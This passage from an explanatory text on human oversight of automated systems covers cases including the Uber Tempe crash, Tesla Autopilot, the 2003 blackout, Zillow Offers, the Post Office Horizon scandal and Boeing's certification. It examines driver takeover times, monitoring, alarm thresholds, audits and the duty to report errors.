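Uber had reason to expect this behaviour. In the previous year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. A camera recorded the operators' faces, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, while companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019).

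The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### How long drivers take

A firm that relies on a person as a backup needs to measure realistically how long that person takes to respond, which Boeing did not do for MCAS.

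Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and responded faster if the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. Times also varied more in conditions with longer averages, so a designer can't add the same safety margin in every situation.

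In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control without time pressure. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds.

Drivers still need time to regain full control after putting a hand on the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In another simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Participants in such studies usually know that they may have to take over, so drivers caught by surprise on real roads could respond more slowly.

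An average takeover time also doesn't show how many drivers respond much more slowly, and these drivers are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The average is then 2.8 seconds, but about one driver in twelve takes more than five seconds, and one in a hundred takes more than eight.

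### A time budget for the Tempe crash

A driver can stop in time only if:

speed × takeover time + braking distance ≤ distance at which the hazard is detectable

At 45 mph, a car travels 66 feet a second. The Uber car came out of a curve 243 feet from the point of impact, where the NTSB thought an attentive driver could be expected to see Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by starting to brake within 1.9 seconds. The car would have covered 125 feet in that time, leaving 118 feet for braking. Uber's sensors had first detected her at about 350 feet. The table uses both the 243-foot and 350-foot distances.

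| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Within 243 feet? | Within 350 feet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds (NTSB's limit) | 125 feet | 243 feet | Just | Yes |
| 2.7 seconds (average of 129 studies) | 178 feet | 296 feet | No | Yes |
| 4.6 seconds (median, watching the road) | 304 feet | 422 feet | No | No |
| 6.1 seconds (median, reading) | 403 feet | 521 feet | No | No |

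A driver already watching the road could have taken over in time, because they would have had to react only to the pedestrian. A driver who waited for the car's alert could not have, since it sounded when the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian.

Slowing down might have given Herzberg time to get across, even if the car did not stop. Police later found that a driver moving slowly towards the site could see a person at the edge of the road from 637 feet away. That distance is enough for every row in the table, but Herzberg had probably not stepped into the road when the car was that far away.

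Driving more slowly greatly shortens the distance needed to stop, because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. At 25 mph, the limit Uber adopted when it resumed testing, a driver who takes 4.6 seconds to take over needs about 205 feet to stop. At 45 mph, the slowest driver in a hundred from the earlier illustration takes eight seconds to take over and needs about 646 feet. That exceeds the 591-foot range of the car's long-range radar, so even an alert at the earliest possible detection would come too late for that driver.

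### Alternatives to relying on a quick response

If some operators will always be too slow, the system should be able to reach a safe state without them. A trading firm can use a kill switch, and a car can brake. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked ideally. However, the British research centre Thatcham Research also found on a test track that the same model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it. Uber has since enabled Volvo's braking and removed the one-second suppression. It reported no increase in false alarms at 25 mph, but that doesn't show how the change would work at 45 mph.

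An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the closest its crew can come is to hold a nose angle and thrust known to keep it level while they work out what has failed.

Uber's software could have given the operator more time by alerting her as soon as it changed its classification of the object it had detected. To stop the car, she had to brake about two seconds before impact. An alert at the first change, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have left her 3.2 seconds to take over. Waiting for the second change would have cut that to 2.2 seconds, less than the average takeover time. But an alert for every uncertain classification may sound many times an hour, and operators may learn to ignore it.

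Practice prevents the loss of skill that concerned Bainbridge, but it has to resemble the real emergency. Both co-pilots on flight 447 had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months. The exercise was set at low altitude and did not include the stream of fault messages they faced over the Atlantic. The BEA also pointed to crews' lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude, where pilots must move the controls much more gently.

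Casner and colleagues (2014) tested the skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Casner and colleagues (2013) had found that pilots dealt well with emergencies presented the way they had practised them, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the same events came as a surprise. Practising unannounced failures in a simulator might therefore help pilots more than extra hours of hand flying.

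People should be able to take over from a system without relying on the component that failed. The unreliable-airspeed procedure met this condition, but flight 447's guidance bars used data from the failed probes, and its stall warning stopped when the measured speed was too low. The BEA recommended that regulators review how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds and consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack.

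### Monitoring the driver's attention

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. For years, Autopilot checked the driver's attention mainly by measuring force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published the results of its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot very freely but had a weak system for keeping them engaged.

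These figures don't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA did not compare them with the miles people drove with and without it. They may also be too low, since Tesla mostly learned of crashes severe enough to trigger devices such as airbags. Automation could still save many lives. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died in highway crashes in 2018, and that human error can be linked to the large majority of such crashes.

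In December 2023, while NHTSA was still investigating, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings and checks through a software update. After crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated driving systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The institute also studied 14 first-time Autopilot users, who drove about 12,000 miles with the system over a month and received 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week they let far fewer warnings escalate, which could easily have looked like better attention, but they had also learned how the reminders worked and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after the alerts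 stopped.

A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures attention more directly, but it needs to sound an alarm during the drive. In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. An alarm that sounded after three seconds of looking down would have gone off repeatedly before the final glance, but during that glance it would have sounded only about a second before the last moment to brake. Attention monitoring would therefore have helped mainly by stopping the habit of looking down earlier in the drive or by making the car pull over after several warnings.

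Courts and state regulators have also begun to hold Tesla partly responsible for how people use Autopilot. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a driver reached for his dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a woman standing nearby. Tesla argued that the driver was solely at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla, and awarded about $243 million in damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

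### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system and the company behind it. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even though they had only limited control over what happened. Flight 447 is one of her main examples.

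Her argument fits the Tempe case well on who was punished. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. The argument fits less well on how much control the operator had. The brakes and steering worked, but she chose to watch a show, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

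But Uber had given the operator a job that few people could do reliably. Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of driving between breaks, although people struggle to stay vigilant for much more than half an hour when little happens. It had also removed the second operator and turned off the Volvo's own automatic braking. The operator's fault doesn't reduce Uber's, and of the two, only Uber could have changed the design.

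The pilots of flight 447 had less control than the operator in Tempe, because the aircraft gave them misleading information. They could still have kept it level, as other crews had done after similar failures. They were not responsible for the failed probes. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France had recognised deficiencies in the probes, and that modifications to the aircraft began only two days before the crash. Europe's aviation regulator had confirmed how serious the failures were but decided not to make the modifications mandatory.

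The BEA listed the crew's errors among the causes but addressed its 41 safety recommendations to aviation authorities, and French courts tried Air France and Airbus for manslaughter. Because the official response did not blame only the pilots, the case supports Elish's warning about limited control better than her claim that the operator shields the system from blame.

A firm can check whether it is creating a moral crumple zone before an accident happens, by measuring how long its operators take to respond to unannounced failures and comparing the slowest responses with the time the system allows. Uber's alert left 0.2 seconds, less than the fastest average response time in the 129 driving studies.

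## Detecting errors while the system is running

An operator can take over from a failing system only after learning that it is failing. A firm should therefore monitor whether the system is working at all, whether its inputs still resemble those the firm tested it on, and whether its decisions turn out well.

The company could check every few minutes that the supplier-payment agent is still processing invoices. Each week it could check whether the mix of suppliers and currencies has changed, and each month it could count the payments that suppliers dispute. It needs all three because an agent can process invoices without interruption while paying a fraudster. Outcome checks, such as a bank's backtest, come closest to measuring what a firm cares about, but they usually take the longest.

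### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across parts of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. The failure began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines.

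FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit. Shortly after 14:14, it got stuck on one event and stopped producing alarms. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the program with the bug had four million lines of code. The rest of the control system still collected accurate readings, so the operators could have looked up the state of any line, but they didn't know they needed to.

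| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup. Automatic pages go to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44% of its rated load |
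| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server. Its diagnostics find every program running, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again with confirmation of the 14:27 event. The operator answers that he has had no alarms and sees no problem |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing on the computers seems to be updating |
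| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects under the extra load, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio |

The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was normal, so they dismissed callers who were right. AEP also came to doubt its own evidence, and a minute after the 15:19 call it decided to treat the recorded event as a "fluke".

The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw the region's grid reliability, should have been a second line of defence. Its state estimator combined measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and flows, and a second program used the result to test what would happen if another line failed. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute runs while he fixed this, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. His colleagues noticed at about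 14:40, but by then another line had failed and the estimator's data did not show it. MISO had both programs fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the failure spread.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, counts FirstEnergy's inability to detect an alarm failure as a necessary cause of the blackout. Earlier detection would have given the operators more time, but it might not have been enough to prevent the blackout. By about 15:46 the only remaining remedy was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, and the U.S.-Canada task force thought it might already have been too late. NERC also found that FirstEnergy had no effective plan for cutting demand.

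### Monitoring the monitor

The lack of alarms should itself have raised suspicion. NERC notes that operators would normally have expected scores of routine alarms in the 90 minutes that passed before they suspected a fault. If alarms normally arrive at random at 40 an hour, the chance of none in a given 15 minutes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A rule that treated 15 minutes without an alarm as a fault would have alerted FirstEnergy by about 14:30, 35 minutes before it lost the first major line.

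A system that rarely produces alarms needs a different method, because silence is normal for it. It can send a regular signal, or heartbeat, to a separate program that alerts staff if the signal stops. The signal has to pass through the part that might fail. A heartbeat showing only that FirstEnergy's alarm program was running would have missed the fault, as the restart diagnostics did. A better test would have been to feed an artificial line failure into the program every minute and check that it produced an alarm.

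NERC's *TOP-010-1* now similarly requires North American grid operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room operators when their alarm software fails, and *IRO-018-1(i)* extends this to regional overseers such as MISO. Notifying the operators matters because FirstEnergy's automatic pages reached only the IT staff. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), the monitor may be part of the same system as the alarms but must not fail along with them. Running the monitor on a separate machine is safer, since FirstEnergy's stuck software moved to the backup server and that server failed too.

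Control rooms still lose their monitoring systems fairly often. NERC's *Preventable SCADA/EMS Events* counts 74 complete losses of monitoring or control lasting more than 30 minutes each between April 2012 and January 2014, or more than three a month. NERC later analysed 521 failures of varying severity that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced another lesson in June 2026 about a failover, the switch from a failed system to its backup.

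Operators need a second source of information that doesn't depend on the alarms. Many other control rooms had a map board, a wall display of the main lines and power plants, but FirstEnergy's did not. Telephone callers were a good second source, but the operators checked their reports against an alarm system that wasn't showing the alarms it should have. When an outsider reports something the alarms haven't shown, the operator should instead look up the original reading and test the alarm.

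### Checking the inputs

A monitoring system can be running and still miss a danger because its data is wrong. MISO had another tool for watching critical lines, and it was running on 14 August. But its information about failed lines wasn't updated in real time, so after 15:05 it still treated the first of FirstEnergy's lost lines as in service. NERC found that current data could have revealed the danger of an overload by 15:10. *Situational Awareness*, from ReliabilityFirst, a regional grid reliability body, calls for monitoring systems that are accurate as well as running 99.99% of the time.

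NERC suggests simple input checks that flag readings if they fall outside a set range, haven't changed within a set time, or were typed in over the measured value. The check for unchanged readings would have caught the flat lines that FirstEnergy's chart recorders drew after the servers failed.

Detecting a gradual change in a system's inputs requires a statistical check, because each input may look normal by itself. Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants were self-employed when it tested its credit model. With 1,000 applications a month, chance would rarely move that share by more than 2 percentage points, so a rise to 15% would stand out within a month. The lender could then test the model on self-employed borrowers long before the new loans could default.

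Input checks can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome being predicted. For example, a three-bedroom house has the same description before and after buyers become less willing to pay for it.

### Zillow Offers

The US property website Zillow began buying houses to renovate and resell in 2018, through a business called Zillow Offers. Its offers relied on software that estimated what each house would sell for. From February 2021, Zillow also used the Zestimate, the valuation it publishes on its website, as an opening cash offer for some houses.

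Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its house-buying business and lay off about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back.

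Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to finish buying. It held about 9,800 houses and had contracts to buy 8,200 more, according to RISMedia (2021), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. It was therefore exposed to losses on nearly twice as many houses as it held.

Zillow's main explanation was forecast error. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found prices too hard to forecast six months ahead and thought the business would need too much capital.

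In October, however, Zillow had said it was pausing purchases because of a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). A backlog would explain why it sold so few houses, and Zillow blamed capacity for its low revenue. A backlog alone doesn't make a company pay too much, but it could have made the forecasting problem worse, because a house that waits longer for renovation needs a price forecast further ahead.

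That November, former employees told the *Wall Street Journal* that Zillow had restricted its pricing experts' ability to change the algorithm's prices while it was trying to buy more houses. Zillow did not address this in its announcement. If they are right, Zillow weakened a check just as it was making more decisions, though nobody outside the company can tell whether the experts' changes had been improving the prices.

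Adverse selection could also have contributed. Owners know about defects such as damp in the basement, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose an algorithm overvalues half of all houses by 5% and undervalues the other half by 5%, so that its average error is zero. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the houses the company buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average.

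Zillow's published figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but its internal records might be. Zillow could have compared its estimates with the eventual sale prices of houses whose owners had refused its offers. If the estimates were too high for those houses as well, the forecasts were wrong. If they were too high only for the houses Zillow bought, adverse selection would be the more likely cause.

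### When results arrive too late

A company that resells houses learns the true quality of each purchase only when it sells. Suppose resale margins vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the true average margin falls by 3 points. The number of sales at which that fall equals two standard errors is:

n = (2 × 8 ÷ 3)² ≈ 28

With an alarm set at two standard errors, 28 sales would still give only a 50% chance of detecting the fall. A 90% chance takes about 77 sales. Both numbers are less than one day's purchases for a company that buys 100 houses a day, close to Zillow's average of 105 in its last full quarter of buying. But if each house takes 90 days to resell, the company will have bought 9,000 houses before the first resale. At an average price of $400,000, an unexpected 3% shortfall on those houses would cost $108 million.

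Some houses will sell sooner, but those are probably the ones in the best condition or in the greatest demand, so their margins may make the whole stock look more profitable than it is.

Independent appraisals of a sample can shorten the wait. Suppose an appraiser values 10 of each day's 100 purchases without seeing the price or the algorithm's estimate. Assume appraisal errors raise the standard deviation from 8 points to 10. The company then needs about 120 appraisals, or 12 days of sampling, for a 90% chance of detecting the fall. If each appraisal takes a week to come back, the company learns of the problem after 19 days and 1,900 purchases. At $500 each, the appraisals cost $60,000, while avoiding the other 7,100 purchases saves about $85 million.

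Appraisals show whether the company is overpaying today, but not whether prices will fall before it resells. The share of owners who accept its offers is a faster and cheaper signal. If that share jumps from 10% to 15% while the company's terms stay the same, the offers have probably become too generous.

The company should also limit its open exposure, meaning the houses it owns plus those it has agreed to buy. A limit of 3,000 would cut the loss in the example from $108 million to $36 million. Like a trading firm's hard limits, the limit has to block further purchases automatically. It would also slow the company down, because if houses take 90 days to resell, a limit of 3,000 allows only about 33 purchases a day. The company could start with a low limit and raise it as good results come in.

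Sale prices may also be a less independent test than they appear. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) studies the Zestimate rather than Zillow Offers, and describes a feedback loop in which buyers rely on the published estimate, sale prices move towards it, and the algorithm then seems more accurate than it is. It found that the algorithm's stated confidence dropped abruptly when Zillow updated the algorithm in June 2021, and concluded that an overconfident version had been in use without oversight until then.

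### Setting an alarm threshold

A sensitive alarm detects problems sooner but produces more false alarms. To choose the threshold, a firm needs to know how much the measure normally varies, what size of change matters, and how much a false alarm and a week's delay in detection would each cost.

Suppose the house-buying company resells 28 houses a week in each of 25 cities and compares each city's average margin with its normal level. The standard error of that average is about 1.5 points. In five cities a year, the true margin falls by 3 points. Each week before the alarm costs the company $336,000 (28 houses at $12,000 each). A false alarm costs $20,000 because the company pauses its purchases in that city while it investigates. The wait in the table starts when the affected houses begin to sell.

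| Alarm if the average falls by | False alarms a year | Average wait for a real 3-point fall | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 206 | 1.2 weeks | $6.1 million |
| 3 points | 30 | 2 weeks | $4.0 million |
| 4.5 points | 2 | 6.3 weeks | $10.6 million |

The middle threshold is the cheapest of the three. If a false alarm cost only $2,000, the lowest threshold would have the lowest calculated cost, but about 98% of its alarms would be false and staff might stop investigating them. The firm should therefore also check that its staff can investigate every alarm produced by the threshold it chooses.

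These figures assume that margins follow a normal distribution and that houses in the same city vary independently. Both assumptions may be wrong, so the firm should test each threshold on a year or two of past records and count the alarms. It can also track a four-week average alongside the weekly one. The four-week average has half the standard error, which makes a small, lasting fall easier to distinguish from one bad week.

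Thresholds don't prevent alarm floods, in which one fault sets off so many alarms that staff can't find the important one. ISA-18.2, a standard for alarms in industrial plants, treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood. During the 2003 blackout, MISO's staff missed alarms showing that circuit breakers had opened on FirstEnergy's lines. According to the task force, each alarm identified only a breaker, so the operator had to look up which line it belonged to. MISO's analysis of possible further failures also listed several hundred violations around 15:00.

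To reduce alarm floods, the software should group alarms that have the same cause, put those with the worst consequences first and identify the equipment affected. It should also keep alarms that need action separate from routine messages, or staff may ignore both, as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 e-mails about its router. Grouping that hides repeated alarms can also hide a second fault that resembles the first, so the operator should be able to open each group and see every alarm in it.

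## Audit, certification and the duty to report errors

Monitoring can warn operators while a system is running. An auditor looks back over months or years of decisions, including those that set off no alarm, and checks whether the people in charge did what they were supposed to. This check matters because in several serious failures, somebody inside the organisation knew about the error long before anyone corrected it.

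### What an auditor can establish

An auditor can compare thousands of cases, whereas a reviewer judges one at a time and an operator sees the system as it is today. If a fault in an accounting program creates a false loss at 50 of a company's 10,000 branches, each affected branch's manager sees one unexplained loss and may suspect a cashier. An auditor who has all 50 complaints can look for what the branches have in common, such as a recent software update.

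An auditor can compare the system's records with outside evidence, such as bank statements, and find out whether a documented control has ever worked. A signed certificate, such as the one Knight Capital's chief executive gave for the firm's trading controls, can't show whether a control has worked.

Internal auditors work for the organisation and should report to its board rather than to the managers they audit. External auditors have less to fear from those managers, but the client still pays them, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. Both need logs of the system's inputs and decisions, the version running at the time, and who made any changes. They also need access to any records a supplier holds, enough technical skill to question those records, and the independence and standing required for effective challenge of a bank's model. Somebody must also be obliged to act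 on the auditors' findings.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office belongs to the state, but subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run most of its branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. If a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference.

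Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, and each further press of the key recorded the same cash again, four times in all. Horizon's records now showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its records and found more than 100 similar cases going back to 2010, although staff had already corrected most of them.

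Post Office auditors visited branches, counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure, which they assumed was correct. In England and Wales, the Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in those cases.

UK courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to Payne (2025) in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that some 236 went to prison.

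Warnings had reached the Post Office from several directions:

- In 2010 its staff and Fujitsu's discussed a fault that had affected about 60 branches. Their notes warned that it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures.
- In 2011 its external auditor, Ernst & Young, reported weak control over Fujitsu staff's access to the system.
- In 2013 a barrister advised it that a Fujitsu expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of.
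- Second Sight, a forensic firm it had hired, also found problems. The Post Office dismissed the firm in 2015, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recalls.

Better logs alone would not have prevented the subpostmasters' convictions. Fujitsu could extract a detailed record of a branch's transactions, but its contract with the Post Office limited the number of free requests, and the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining one. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing when more than 500 subpostmasters sued it.

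In December 2019 the High Court ruled in that case that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". It found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office settled for about £58 million, most of which went on the subpostmasters' legal costs. It had spent more than £100 million fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and a 2024 law quashed hundreds more.

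Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of the public inquiry's final report in July 2025. He found that employees of the Post Office, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". According to Payne, Williams also reported that at least 59 people contemplated suicide, ten attempted it, and there was a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened.

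That volume focuses on the harm to victims and their compensation. The other five will cover how the harm happened and will be published together. In July 2026 they were still "some months away", because Williams first had to let the people he criticises respond (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). They had still not appeared by the end of November, when police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*).

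### Computer evidence in court

Courts in England and Wales presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The earlier rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, required proof that the computer was working properly, according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission.

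The repeal was practical, because so much evidence comes from computers that a strict rule could require proof for every phone record and e-mail. But the presumption puts the burden on the person least able to meet it. A subpostmaster could see only the screen and the shortfall, not the error log, which Fujitsu held.

It also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit 12 accounts a year. A software fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000, and theft creates a real one in one account in 2,000. The software is right 99.9% of the time, but it produces 120 false shortfalls a year, while theft produces 60 real ones. Two-thirds of the shortfalls are therefore false. A prosecutor who selects accounts that don't balance can't rely on the error rate across all accounts.

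The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026. The presumption was still in force when they returned to the subject on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament's record of that debate, one member had met the minister and thought she preferred changing the Criminal Procedure Rules to legislating, and Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could challenge a system they had no proper access to. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

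Restoring section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters, because Fujitsu employees were willing to vouch for Horizon in court. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall and colleagues, 2021) proposes disclosure in two stages. A party relying on a computer would first hand over records, such as those of known errors and system changes. If these raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. Handing over the records would take little work for a well-run system, which should have them already.

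The problem may also predate Horizon. Some subpostmasters used an earlier program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March that the first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

### Known errors at two investment firms

AXA Rosenberg managed clients' money with computer models. One model estimated the risks of holding different shares, and an optimiser used those estimates to choose a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a coding error in the link between the two. The optimiser received some risks as decimals and others as percentages, and did not convert them to the same scale. It therefore treated a 4% risk entered as 0.04 as a hundred times smaller than one entered as 4, and gave some risks far too little weight.

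An employee found the error in June 2009 and reported it. According to the SEC, the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it at that time. The firm corrected it between September and November. Its chief executive learned of the error in November, after the SEC had announced an inspection, but the firm didn't tell clients until April 2010. In the meantime, it blamed poor returns on factors such as market volatility.

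Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, kept its models' settings in a database that several employees could alter without approval. Staff had recognised the danger by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. By then, one researcher had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen live models. A review of program code alone would have missed these changes because they were made in the database.

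| | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at the firm knew of the problem by | June 2009 | March 2019 |
| The firm corrected it | September to November 2009 | August 2023 |
| Delay | 3 to 5 months | About 53 months |
| Clients' losses, which the firm repaid | $217 million | $165 million |
| Penalty on the firm | $25 million (2011) | $90 million (2025) |

Both firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Rosenberg did the same, paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry.

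AXA Rosenberg's error cost clients an average of about $7 million a month. On the rough assumption that the losses were spread evenly, only $20 million to $35 million of them came after the employee found the error, so the firm's failure to detect it for two years did more damage than the delay in fixing it. At Two Sigma, the delay in fixing did more damage, because the firm knew of the weakness before the researcher used it and could have prevented the whole loss by restricting access to the database.

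Client complaints would have been an unreliable way to detect the problem at Two Sigma. The unauthorised model changes cost some funds $165 million but earned others more than $400 million, and investors rarely complain about unexplained profits. In September 2025 US prosecutors charged the former researcher with fraud, alleging that he had altered the models to increase his pay.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

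The FAA authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to approve designs and tests on its behalf, because certification requires thousands of detailed checks and the manufacturer has far more specialists than the regulator. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees during the 737 MAX's development, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

The FAA can keep the riskiest certification work for itself, but only if it knows which work is riskiest. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In 2021 he also concluded that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the software that could push the aircraft's nose down, until after the first crash.

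These employees had a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for their pay. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision. The committee also found that four of these employees knew about the Boeing test pilot's slow response to MCAS in the simulator, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

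Boeing learned in August 2017 that a warning meant to show when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings did not work on most MAX aircraft, because it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. An employee acting for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the agency or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The warning could not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped mechanics and pilots find the faulty sensor.

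The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA approves each employee who will act for it and assigns advisers whom they can contact directly.
- Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command.
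- The FAA must review the assumptions about pilots' responses before delegating work on critical new features.
- Manufacturers' employees who report safety problems have legal protection from retaliation.

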